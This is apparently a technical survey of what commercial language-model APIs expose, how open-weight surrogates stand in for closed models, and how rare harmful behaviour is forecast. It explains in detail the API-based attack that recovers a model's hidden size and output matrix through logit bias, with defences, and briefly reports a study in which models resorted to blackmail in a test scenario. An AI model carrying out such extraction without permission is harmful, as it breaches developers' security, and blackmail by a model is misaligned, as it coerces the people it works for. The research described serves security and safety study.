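OpenRouter passes requests on to other companies that run the models. OpenRouter's *Parameters* lists a limit of 20 alternative tokens and a logit bias from -100 to 100, but support for both depends on the company running the chosen model. OpenRouter's *ChatTokenLogprobs* describes a response format with a separate list for the tokens of a refusal. This list could help researchers study how firmly a model refuses, if the company running the model supplies the log-probabilities.

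Hosts of open-weight models have less to protect because the weights are already public. For example, DeepSeek released V4 Pro for download under the permissive MIT licence, according to NVIDIA (2026), so nobody needs to reconstruct part of that model through an API. A host that withheld log-probabilities would mainly lose customers to hosts that provide them.

However, hosts also serve private models that customers have fine-tuned, and the owners of those models may well want strict limits on log-probabilities. A host may also have something to hide, such as serving a copy of the model with heavily rounded weights because it is cheaper to run. Log-probabilities can help expose this.

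None of these hosts advertises the full next-token distribution, even for models with public weights. This fits the suggestion by Finlayson and colleagues that the main obstacle is the cost of sending so much data. Secrecy can't be the reason, because anyone can compute the same probabilities from the weights.

### Activations, expert choices and embeddings

The closed developers' main interfaces offer no way to request activations. OpenAI's *Chat* reference lists five operations on chat replies: create, retrieve, list, update and delete. The response fields listed by Anthropic and xAI include text, token counts and tool calls, but no internal vectors. LiteLLM's list of the operations its software supports on Google's business platform includes chat, embeddings, fine-tuning, speech and images, but nothing that returns activations. These lists don't cover every product the companies sell,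 and they wouldn't include private arrangements with selected researchers. But an ordinary customer who wants activations has to use an open-weight model, on their own machines or through a research service such as NDIF.

Among the commercial hosts, Fireworks AI comes closest to offering access to activations. Many large models are mixtures of experts, with layers that contain many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Fireworks can return the router's selections for every token and every such layer. DeepSeek V3 has 58 of these layers and uses eight experts in each, so each token has 464 small numbers. With the echo setting, Fireworks also returns the selections for the prompt.

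Fireworks provides this data to help customers train models. In reinforcement learning, one program generates replies and another uses them to update the model. Small numerical differences can make the two programs select different experts for the same token, so the update applies to a slightly different computation from the one that produced the reply. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) identifies this mismatch as a key cause of unstable training and proposes recording the expert selections during generation and reusing them during the update.

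The selections show which parts of the model processed a token, but not what those parts computed. A researcher could use them to check whether certain experts handle medical text, but couldn't use them to train an ordinary activation probe or steer the model. They are far smaller than a set of activations, which can run to hundreds of thousands of numbers per token. For a closed model, their dimensions would still reveal how many mixture-of-experts layers the model has and how many experts each layer uses.

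Many developers also sell embeddings, which are easy to confuse with activations because both are vectors. An embeddings endpoint turns a piece of text into one vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so software can search documents by meaning. Google lets customers specify what the vector is for, such as document retrieval, classification, clustering or fact verification.

Researchers can learn almost nothing from an embedding about how a chat model reached an answer. The embedding normally comes from a separate model that the developer trained to compare texts. Even if the developer built that model from a chat model, the further training changed its internal computation. The endpoint also returns one vector for the whole text, whereas a probe for deception may need the activation at a particular token and layer while the chat model is writing its reply. Researchers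 also cannot use embeddings for causal experiments, because they cannot change an embedding and have the chat model continue from it.

### Providers compared, December 2026

The table gives each provider's documented or reported position as of early December 2026, except for the Google entries, which date from August. "Unclear" means there is no firm evidence either way. The limit is the largest number of likely tokens the API lists at each position.

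| Provider and models | Log-probabilities | Limit | Logit bias | Activations | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | No | None | Unclear | No | No setting restores them; GPT-6.2 Astra is probably the same |
| OpenAI, models with effort "none" | Yes | 20 | -100 to 100, perhaps not on every model | No | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Yes, on Vertex AI | 20 | Unclear | No | The Gemini API began refusing in October 2025 |
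| Google, Gemini 3.x | No | None | Unclear | No | Gemini 4 is unclear |
| Anthropic, Claude | No | None | No | No | Compatibility service ignores the request |
| xAI, before Grok 4.20 | Yes | 8 | No | No | Older models only |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 and newer | No | None | No | No | API ignores the request |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Probably | Unclear | Probably not | No | Probably available during reasoning too |
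| DeepInfra | Yes | 20 | Unclear | No | Alternatives only in the OpenAI-style interface |
| Together AI | Yes | 20 | Unclear | No | Customer must request them |
| Fireworks AI | Yes, prompts included | 5 by default | -100 to 100 | No, but returns expert choices | Limit varies by deployment |
| OpenRouter | Depends on the model's provider | 20 | -100 to 100 | No | Provider must support each setting |

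## Open-weight models as stand-ins for closed ones

When an API returns only text, a researcher has to estimate probabilities by counting sampled replies, and the cost depends on the precision needed. If an answer has probability $p$, the standard error of the estimate after $n$ independent replies is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

a formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for questions scored 0 or 1. Estimating a probability of 0.3 to a standard error of 0.01 therefore takes 0.21/0.0001 = 2,100 replies.

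Rare behaviour takes many more replies to detect. If it occurs with probability $p$ in each reply, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ replies is $1-(1-p)^n$, which reaches 95% when $n$ is about $3/p$. For a one-in-100,000 behaviour, that is about 300,000 replies. At GPT-6 Astra's output price, with 1,000 tokens per reply, the 2,100 replies cost $105 and the 300,000 cost $15,000. Even then, a single sighting would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

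One request that returns log-probabilities can replace either experiment if the behaviour depends on a single token and that token is in the returned list. A one-in-100,000 token has a log-probability of about -11.5. The list can include even less likely tokens when the top token has nearly all the probability, as in the GPT-4.1 output described earlier, which went down to almost -20. But if the probability is spread over many words, 20 likelier tokens can easily fill the list and leave the rare one out.

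Log-probabilities also make ordinary tests more precise. Miller splits the variance of a test score into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to the random sampling of each answer. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, sampling accounts for two-thirds of the variance. Reading the probability of the correct token removes that entire two-thirds, while averaging six sampled answers per question removes five-ninths of the total variance. But reading the probability works only if the model answers without reasoning first.

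### Forecasting rare behaviour

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used output probabilities to predict failures in deployments much larger than their tests. Most of them worked at Anthropic and could read these probabilities for Claude models. They generated prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then computed the probability that each prompt would produce one fixed harmful answer. Prompts with a one-in-a-million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing that answer both look safe after a single reply, but the difference between them helps predict how likely the worst untested prompt is to produce it.

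The forecast uses a transformed score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores the relationship

$$\ln(\text{fraction of prompts scoring above } \psi) = a\psi + b$$

is roughly a straight line. The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in a test and extended the line. In practice, $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose (these numbers are invented) the worst of 100 prompts has $p = 10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $p = 10^{-3}$. Then $-\ln p$ has halved, from 13.8 to 6.9. Halving it again predicts about 3% for the worst of 10,000 prompts, and once more gives 18% for the worst of 100,000. A test that sampled one reply to each of the first 1,000 prompts would probably have found nothing.

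Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. That is coarse but enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand one. Across all their test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler curve fitted to all the scores.

Testing for a fixed answer misses replies that give the same instructions in different words. So in a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total, and looked for telltale keywords. The forecasts were still fairly accurate, correctly predicting in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The method doesn't cover attackers who adapt their prompts, because it assumes that later prompts resemble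 the tested ones.

Outsiders can't use log-probabilities to score a fixed answer on Claude, because its API doesn't return them. Even with an API that does, scoring a fixed answer in one request requires a feature like echo, which can return log-probabilities for text supplied in the prompt.

With more access, researchers can also use fewer samples to estimate how often a model gives harmful replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, steered a copy of a model towards harmful replies, sampled from the copy and corrected for the steering. If the copy was 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a reply, they counted that reply as a thousandth of one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original and counting the harmful replies. It also required access to activations, for the steering, and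 the original model's probability for every sampled reply. An unrelated open-weight model could in principle supply the candidate replies, but the correction would still require the closed model's probabilities.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used only text output to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long replies. They generated random prompts from an open-weight model's token vectors, kept the prompts with the longest replies, tried variations on those and repeated the process. If each of three rounds keeps the top tenth, the remaining prompts represent the top 0.1%. As few as 200 replies were enough for an estimate. However, the estimate applies to these artificial prompts rather than to what real users type, and it depends on which open-weight model generates them.

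That study didn't need the open-weight model to behave like the closed one, but its method assumes that a prompt always gets the same reply. This normally requires a temperature of 0, which newer Claude models reject.

### Probabilities after hidden reasoning

If a model reasons before it answers, the overall probability of answer $a$ to prompt $x$ is an average over every chain of reasoning $r$ that the model might write:

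$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r).$$

A log-probability returned with the answer gives only $P(a \mid x, r)$ for the one chain the model wrote. Suppose 70% of chains lead to "yes" with probability 0.99 and the rest lead to "yes" with probability 0.01. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.696, but any single request returns either 0.99 or 0.01, so the researcher still has to sample repeatedly. Averaging the returned probabilities instead of counting answers would reduce the number of replies needed by only about 5% in this example.

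Written reasoning narrows the final distribution in practice. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o grade other models' answers, with and without a short explanation before the grade. On a scale rescaled to 0–1, the average standard deviation of the grade distribution was 0.103 without the explanation and 0.039 with it. When GPT-4o chose the better of two answers, the figures were 0.065 and 0.002. The researchers attribute the narrowing to the model committing to one line of reasoning. GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model in OpenAI's sense, but a long hidden chain of thought should have at least as strong an effect.

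*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) approximates the average over reasoning chains by considering alternatives to a few influential reasoning tokens, one token at a time. This requires the probabilities of the reasoning tokens, which developers don't return if they hide the reasoning.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain of thought is inadequate evidence of why a model acted as it did. Using open-weight reasoning models, they cut chains off at successive sentences and regenerated the rest 100 times from each point. In a test scenario where the models resorted to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had very little effect on the outcome, while sentences about planning the blackmail had more. Someone reading one chain could easily have concluded the opposite. A customer can't run this experiment on a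 model whose reasoning is hidden, because it requires restarting the model partway through the chain. The obvious alternative is to run it on an open-weight model, though the result may not carry over to the closed one.

### Agreement on answers and on reasons

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested how well such results carry over. An open-weight model studied in place of a closed one is called a surrogate model, and these researchers, at Meta, compared eleven models in pairs:

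- four Llama models: 3.1-8B, 3.1-70B, 3.3-70B and Llama 4 Maverick
- four Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters
- GPT-4o and GPT-4.1
- Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

They left out Claude and the GPT-5 family for lack of log-probabilities, although GPT-5.1 and some later models return them with reasoning switched off.

Their main test used BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 prompts they read the log-probabilities of "true" and "false" at the first token of the answer and subtracted one from the other. The result is the log-odds,

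$$\ell = \ln P(\text{true}) - \ln P(\text{false}) = h \cdot (w_{\text{true}} - w_{\text{false}}),$$

where $h$ is the final activation and each $w$ is that token's row of the output matrix. The unknown constant shared by all logits cancels. Two numbers from an API therefore measure the closed model's final activation along one direction, without revealing the activation itself.

To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, the researchers deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in log-odds, called a leave-one-out attribution. If deleting a sentence lowers the log-odds from 4 to 1, its attribution is 3, which means the sentence pushed the model towards "true". The researchers collected 27,516 attributions per model, including some for the question and the instructions.

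They compared models by $r^2$, the share of variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. The table gives the median over all pairs of models. ANLI (logical inference) and RACE (reading comprehension) have more than two answer options, so their rows use a related measure and aren't directly comparable with the others. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two options fits a sentence.

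| Test | Agreement on log-odds | Agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| BoolQ, deleting single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| ANLI, three rounds | 0.443 to 0.531 | 0.265 to 0.308 |
| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 |

Attribution agreement between models was lower than answer agreement in all 55 BoolQ pairs, and in 360 of 385 comparisons across all the tests. The paper concludes that models often give the same answer for different reasons.

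I'd put less weight on the gap than that summary does.

BoolQ prompts fall into two clusters, depending on whether the correct answer is "true" or "false". Any two competent models have high log-odds in one cluster and low log-odds in the other, so their log-odds correlate strongly even if their confidence within each cluster is unrelated. An attribution is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so this effect mostly cancels.

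Chlenski and colleagues checked this by splitting the prompts by answer. Among prompts whose answer is "true", agreement on log-odds falls to 0.498, compared with 0.428 for attributions. Among those whose answer is "false", the gap disappears, with 0.407 for log-odds and 0.429 for attributions. Among prompts that both models get right, agreement is higher on attributions than on log-odds, at 0.559 against 0.214 for "true" and 0.508 against 0.197 for "false".

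The moderate agreement on attributions is the more reliable result. Random noise explains almost none of the shortfall, since repeated runs of the same models would allow an $r^2$ of at least 0.913. Prompt layout doesn't explain the agreement either. For sentences in the passage alone, the agreement is 0.404, and it drops to 0.017 when the researchers shuffle attributions between sentences in matching positions on prompts with matching answers. A surrogate therefore captures some information about which evidence another model uses, but leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

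Median attribution agreement was also 0.404 between the five models that the researchers ran themselves and the six they reached through APIs. But only half of these 30 "open-to-closed" pairs involve a model whose weights are private, because three of the six API models were large Llama models, which anyone can download. The researchers used an API for those three because they lacked the computing capacity to run them.

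The APIs also returned only the 19 most likely tokens. When a model was almost certain of "true", "false" could be missing from the list, and the researchers excluded those cases from the BoolQ results. This typically removed a quarter of the attributions for pairs involving GPT-4.1. The results therefore leave out the cases where the closed models were most confident.

### The access-validity inversion

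The researchers could also compare internal measurements for the five models they ran themselves. Attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it gathers information, agreed closely between models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904. The distance the final activation moved when the researchers deleted a sentence also agreed closely, at 0.843, but the direction of that movement relative to the true-or-false axis agreed much less, at 0.201.

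One model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another model's attributions ($r^2$ of about 0.002). Chlenski and colleagues call this an access-validity inversion, meaning that measurements requiring access to a model's internals look stable across models but predict causes poorly, while deleting text through an API measures causes directly.

The design supports only part of this. Attention weights can't be negative, so they could not have predicted an attribution's sign, which depends on which answer the sentence favours. Average attention explains 0.199 of the variation in the size of attributions, which is still low but a hundred times higher than for signed attributions.

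The instructions in the prompt also distort the comparison, because deleting them moves the activation a long way without changing the answer much. The size of one model's movement explains only 0.108 of the size of another's attributions over the whole prompt, but 0.425 for passage sentences alone. The size of the movement is therefore quite a good guide to how much a piece of evidence matters, though not to which answer it favours. Counting only passage sentences also lowers the agreement between models on the size of the movement from 0.843 to 0.599, so part of the apparent stability came from the instructions.

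The study's measure of validity also favours the API method. It scores attributions by how well they predict the effect of deleting text, and another model's leave-one-out attributions measure that same effect on a different model. The study didn't test steering vectors or activation patching (copying activations from one run into another), which are closer to what researchers want internal access for. Its results show that similar attention patterns are poor evidence that two models use the same reasons. Because the study had no access to a closed model's own activations, it doesn't show that they would be less informative than the model's log-probabilities.

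### When a surrogate is good enough

An open-weight model is a much more reliable stand-in on some prompts than on others. The researchers ranked prompts by how strongly a single sentence in the passage supported the answer of Qwen 2.5-14B, the best surrogate for GPT-4o among the models they ran themselves. In the top third, Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% from choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question. On the remaining prompts, the two models matched 47% of the time. The ranking needs no data from the closed model, so a researcher could use it even where the API returns only text, but couldn't confirm that it works for that model.

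Qwen's confidence in its answer was not a reliable sign that its most influential sentence would match another model's. Across the six models reached through APIs, the sentences matched slightly less often on the third of prompts where Qwen was most confident.

The surrogate, Qwen, did worst when it gave the right answer and one of those six models gave a wrong one, which is when an auditor would most want help. In those cases, the two models' most influential sentences matched only 40% to 49% of the time, even on the prompts that the ranking marked as favourable. When both made the same mistake, the sentences matched 66% to 80% of the time. A surrogate can therefore help explain errors that both models make, but an auditor can't assume that it explains errors made only by the audited model.

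Choosing a model from the same family helps only a little, since median attribution agreement on BoolQ was 0.489 within families and 0.439 across them. Agreement on log-odds is a better guide for choosing between surrogates, although it overstates how good the chosen one is. Pairs that ranked high on it nearly always ranked high on attribution agreement too, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

An open-weight model that passes one test as a stand-in for a closed model may still fail another. In a separate experiment on 400 ANLI questions, the researchers replaced the system prompt, the general instructions that precede a question, with ten alternatives. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had similar log-odds under the new prompts, with an average $r^2$ of 0.840, but the changes in log-odds that the prompts caused were only weakly correlated between the two models, with an $r^2$ of 0.095. If two models from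 the same developer respond so differently to new instructions, an open-weight model's response is weak evidence of how a closed model would respond.

These checks also go out of date. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in five repeated runs, but those results correlated at only 0.925 with a run from about two months earlier, which suggests the served model or its software had changed.

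The study implies that researchers who base a claim about a closed model on experiments with an open one should measure how closely the two models agree on the same task, under the same kind of intervention. On BoolQ, this takes 30,786 requests per model if the API returns log-probabilities. Replacing each of those requests with 2,100 sampled replies would take about 65 million replies, and sampling would still fail for confident answers. GPT-4.1's log-odds sometimes exceed 30, which puts the rejected answer's probability below one in ten trillion.

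The method also reads the answer from the first token, before any reasoning. To apply it to a reasoning model, researchers would have to average over many reasoning chains for every deleted sentence, and to apply it to open-ended writing, they would need a different score. Researchers can't run the check as designed on GPT-6 Astra or any current Claude model, so claims that a surrogate's reasons or internal mechanisms match those of these models remain largely untested.

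## Recovering a commercial model's output matrix through its API

Researchers study surrogates because developers keep the weights of closed models private. In early 2024, however, a paying customer could recover some of those weights through OpenAI's ordinary API. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the output matrices of two OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for a total of less than $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, and they had OpenAI's permission. The original attack no longer works, because OpenAI stopped logit bias from altering the returned log-probabilities and Google also changed its API.

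### Why logit vectors fill so few dimensions

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens computes 100,000 logits at each position, but these logits can't vary independently. The logit vector is $z = Wh$, a sum of the columns of the output matrix $W$, each multiplied by one entry of the final activation $h$. If the hidden size is $d$, $W$ has only $d$ columns, so every logit vector the model can produce lies in the same $d$-dimensional subspace.

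Suppose the four-token model from earlier has a hidden size of 2 and this output matrix, with rows for "blue", "clear", "grey" and "green":

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Three prompts give three final activations and three logit vectors:

| Prompt | Final activation | blue | clear | grey | green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sky is | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
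| The grass is | (2, -1) | 0 | 3 | -1 | 5 |
| The water is | (2, 1.5) | 5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The "water" activation equals the "sky" activation plus half the "grass" activation, so its logits are the "sky" logits plus half the "grass" logits. With a hidden size of 2, the logits for any further prompt are also some combination of these two rows. Someone who knew the first two rows, and only the logits of "blue" and "clear" in the third, could calculate the rest. The "blue" logit shows that the "sky" row is multiplied by 1, and the "clear" logit then shows that the "grass" row is multiplied by 0.5, so the logits of "grey" and "green" must be 1.5 and 2.5. Four numbers chosen at random would almost never be a combination of the first two rows.

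Log-probabilities are enough for this argument, even though they leave out the constant shared by all the logits. Subtracting each row's value for "blue" from every entry in that row gives (0, -1, -3, -5), (0, 3, -1, 5) and (0, 0.5, -3.5, -2.5), and the third row is still the first plus half the second.

### Reading the hidden size from singular values

For a real model, an attacker collects the logit vectors for $n$ prompts as the columns of a matrix $Q$. Then $Q = WH$, where the columns of $H$ are the final activations. The rank of $Q$, meaning the number of linearly independent columns, can't exceed $d$. It equals $d$ if $W$ and $H$ both have rank $d$, which is nearly always true once $n$ is large enough.

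Rounding errors push each vector slightly out of the shared space, which makes all the columns look independent. The singular value decomposition avoids this problem. It finds perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the vectors extend furthest, and gives each direction a singular value that measures how far the vectors extend along it. The three toy vectors have singular values of 10.7, 5.4 and 0. If the logits were slightly rounded, the last value would be tiny instead of 0. Carlini and colleagues took the hidden size to be the number of singular values before the one where they drop by the largest factor.

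The method was first tested on open-weight models, whose hidden sizes anyone can check. Pythia-1.4B has a hidden size of 2,048. With fewer prompts than that, all the singular values were substantial and the method couldn't find the size. With more than 2,048, the extra singular values were negligible, and the largest drop came at 2,047. The estimate was within one of the true size for five of the six models tested, including LLaMA 65B, which has a hidden size of 8,192.

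The exception was GPT-2 Small, for which the method found a hidden size of 757 instead of 768. At higher numerical precision the model uses all 768 dimensions, but the smallest dozen or so singular values are far below the others. The method therefore counts the dimensions that a model uses noticeably, which usually equals its designed hidden size.

The logits of slightly more than $d$ tokens are enough to find the hidden size $d$, since a matrix with that many rows normally has the same rank as one built from complete logit vectors.

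### What remains unknown about the matrix

The same decomposition gives the output matrix, though not in its original coordinates. It splits $Q$ into $U \Sigma V^\top$, and the product $U\Sigma$ equals $WG$ for some unknown square matrix $G$ with $d$ rows and columns. The outputs can't reveal $G$, because for any invertible choice of it,

$$(WG)(G^{-1}h) = Wh.$$

In the toy model, doubling the first column of $W$ and halving the first entry of every activation leaves every logit unchanged. A real model's earlier layers could produce the altered activations, so two models with different output matrices can behave identically.

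This ambiguity is small compared with what the attacker learns. For a model with the dimensions of gpt-oss-20b, $G$ would have 8.3 million entries, about 1.4% of the 579 million in the output matrix.

An attacker can in principle narrow it further. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains that most models rescale the final activation to a fixed length, which places all the activations on a sphere. Multiplying by $W$ stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and fitting that ellipsoid to the logits leaves only a rotation or reflection unknown. Carlini and colleagues proved that no attack can do better from the outputs alone. They demonstrated the method only on Pythia-14M, a tiny model. The computation grows with up to the sixth power of the hidden size, so doubling the hidden size could require 64 times as much computation.

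If a developer stores each weight in 4 or 8 bits, an attacker might also be able to determine the rotation, because very few choices of $G$ would give every entry a permitted value. Finding the right one is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

### How logit bias exposed the full vector

OpenAI's API listed only the five most likely tokens, but at the time an attacker could use logit bias to push any other token onto the list.

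Take a reference token $R$, such as the likeliest one, and add a bias $b$ to another token $i$. If $S$ is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits after the bias, the API returns

$$y_R = z_R - \ln S, \qquad y_i = z_i + b - \ln S.$$

Both contain the same $\ln S$, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + b.$$

The published paper misprints the plus sign before the bias as a minus sign, as the toy example confirms. Suppose the API lists two tokens and the customer gives "green" a bias of 10. The list then contains "green" at -0.01 and "blue" at -5.01. The difference $y_R - y_i$ is -5, and adding 10 gives 5, the true gap between the logits of "blue" and "green". The printed formula would give -15.

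A bias of 3 gives "grey" the same log-probability as "blue", -0.86, so its unbiased logit is 0 + 3 = 3 below that of "blue". "Clear" is on the list without any bias, 1 below "blue". The four logits relative to "blue" are therefore 0, -1, -3 and -5, which is the complete vector apart from the shared constant.

The list had five places and the reference token took one, so each request revealed four gaps. At that rate, a complete vector for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 25,000 requests, but the researchers needed fewer because they got results for several positions from one request. OpenAI had already blocked a cheaper method in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining echo with log-probabilities.

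### Results on five OpenAI models

The researchers attacked five models that OpenAI offered on 1 January 2024. The table gives upper limits on cost. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the recovered and true weights, after choosing the $G$ that aligns them best.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of hidden size | Cost of full matrix | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
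| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | Not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were exactly right. It asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5, and they deleted the data they had collected. To keep the weights secure, they did not extract the last three matrices, so the costs for those three are projections.

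The errors for ada and babbage are small. In the earlier tests on open-weight models, random weights would have given an error of about 0.02. If ada's weights are of similar size, the recovered matrix is roughly 40 times closer to the true matrix than a random one would be.

The singular values also showed that ada and babbage use LayerNorm, one of the two common ways to rescale the final activation. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the activation's entries, which removes a dimension, while the alternative, RMSNorm, does not. The missing dimension was visible in both models after a correction for constant terms.

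A competitor couldn't run any of these models with the output matrix alone, and Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer". The hidden size is probably more useful commercially, since it often correlates with a model's total number of parameters, which developers of closed models tend to keep secret. The work matters more widely because nobody had previously recovered precise parameters from a deployed transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models.

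### The attack without log-probabilities

Hiding log-probabilities increases the number of requests the attack needs but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker can still find each logit gap by repeatedly halving the range of biases. Carlini and colleagues tested this on simulated interfaces. Searching for one token at a time took ten requests per logit. Biasing many tokens together cut this to 3.7 requests per logit and recovered 18 bits of precision. When the API returned five log-probabilities, the attack took a quarter of a request per logit and recovered 23 bits. They calculated that no method could reduce the 3.7 requests by much more than half.

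Later work recovered the constant shared by all the logits, which log-probabilities can't reveal. Computers store large numbers less precisely than small ones, so the rounding when a bias is added to a logit depends on the logit's actual size. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) used this effect to recover the original logits, including the constant, from only the model's choice of token. The method worked on all 128 test inputs to Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, in each of three widely used serving programs.

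A separate experiment recovered the full output matrix of a small model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a hidden size of 64, again up to an unknown square transform. The recovery included the vector that can be added to every row without changing any probability.

The developer can block this leak with little extra computation by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias. In Chen and Gong's tests, this removed every observed difference between vectors that differed only by a constant, and it didn't change which token the model picked. Even without the fix, the leak adds little to what an attacker can do with a stolen matrix, because the constant doesn't affect the model's predictions. The leak also requires an API that accepts a logit bias.

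### What the defences cost honest users

Carlini and colleagues list several ways to stop the attack or make it more expensive. Most remove something that ordinary customers use.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Blocks it | They can't steer the model's choice of words |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Blocks it | They can ban words but not favour them |
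| Allow logit bias or log-probabilities, but not both in one request | Makes it about ten times as expensive | They can't measure how a bias changes the probabilities |
| Add a wide nonlinear layer before the logits | Blocks it | The model is slower and more expensive to run |
| Add fake dimensions filled with noise | Makes the model look wider than it is | Outputs become very slightly noisy |
| Limit the number of biased requests per prompt | Can hide the hidden size | The developer must track requests across all users |

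The extra layer would have to be wider than the vocabulary, so with 100,000 tokens it would add at least ten billion weights. Adding fake dimensions requires far fewer. The researchers used them to make GPT-2 Small's hidden size appear to be 1,024 instead of 768.

A developer that limits requests must set the limit without reference to the model's true hidden size, since the limit would otherwise reveal it. The limit must also apply to all customers' requests combined, or an attacker could spread requests over many accounts. A developer could instead look for suspicious patterns of requests, but attackers have often evaded such detectors in other settings.

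Tightening the limits on logit bias doesn't stop an attacker from recovering log-probabilities. The researchers considered an API that returns only the top token's log-probability and allows only a bias of 0 or -1, which is too small to bring most tokens to the top. In the toy example, a bias of -1 on "grey" raises the probability of "blue" from 0.702 to 0.718. The size of that rise depends on the original probability of "grey", so an attacker can use it to calculate that this was 0.035. The method needs one request per token and is much less precise, at about 6 bits.

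Nor does storing the weights in fewer bits help. Llama-7B gave away the same hidden size at 4 and 8 bits as at 16.

Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, describe several ways of adding noise to the logits that fail to hide the model's hidden size. If the noise is fresh for every request, an attacker can repeat a prompt and average the noise away, and about 40 repetitions were enough in their tests. If the noise is the same for every prompt, it barely changes the rank. Multiplying the logits by random factors damaged the model's answers and still left the hidden size visible. They also tried sorting random noise into the same order as the logits, so that the most likely tokens would stay on top, but the order alone contained enough structure to reveal the hidden size.

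Their solution generates the noise from a secret key and the final activation. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so averaging repeated queries doesn't remove it. The noise is unrelated from one prompt to the next. They tested versions of this method on Mistral-7B, which has a hidden size of 4,096. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and the KL divergence is between the original and altered predictions.

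| Change to the logits | MMLU score | KL divergence | Did a tested attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.78% | 0 | Yes |
| Gaussian noise on a quarter of them | 55.28% | 0.12 | No |
| Adding 2 to half of them | 49.28% | 0.38 | No |
| Order-preserving curve only | 57.78% | 3.22 | Yes |
| Order-preserving curve, then Gaussian noise on a quarter | 56.55% | 3.27 | No |

Boyle and colleagues prefer the last version because it lowers the model's exam score by only 1.2 percentage points. But for customers who want log-probabilities, it is by far the worst of the effective options in the table. Its KL divergence of 3.27 is more than twice the 1.23 that Kadav and colleagues measured after crude rounding of an output matrix. The ranking of likely tokens barely changes, but a customer couldn't rely on the probabilities to decide which answers need human review. Plain Gaussian noise degrades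 the text more but distorts the probabilities far less. Boyle and colleagues designed both the defence and the attacks on it, so a determined outsider might attack it more successfully.

In Khilar's tests on a toy model with a hidden size of 64, noise hid the matrix much better than it hid the hidden size. The error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but the estimated size was 64 at every noise level, even when the noise was as large as the logits. Mistral's size was easier to hide, probably because a real model uses some dimensions only slightly and noise masks those first.

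### Below the last layer

The attack depends on the output layer being a single matrix multiplication from a small space into a large one. Earlier layers contain nonlinear steps, and Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology to extend it beyond just a single layer". Work from 2025 and 2026 extends the underlying ideas, but none of it recovers an earlier layer of a commercial language model through its API.

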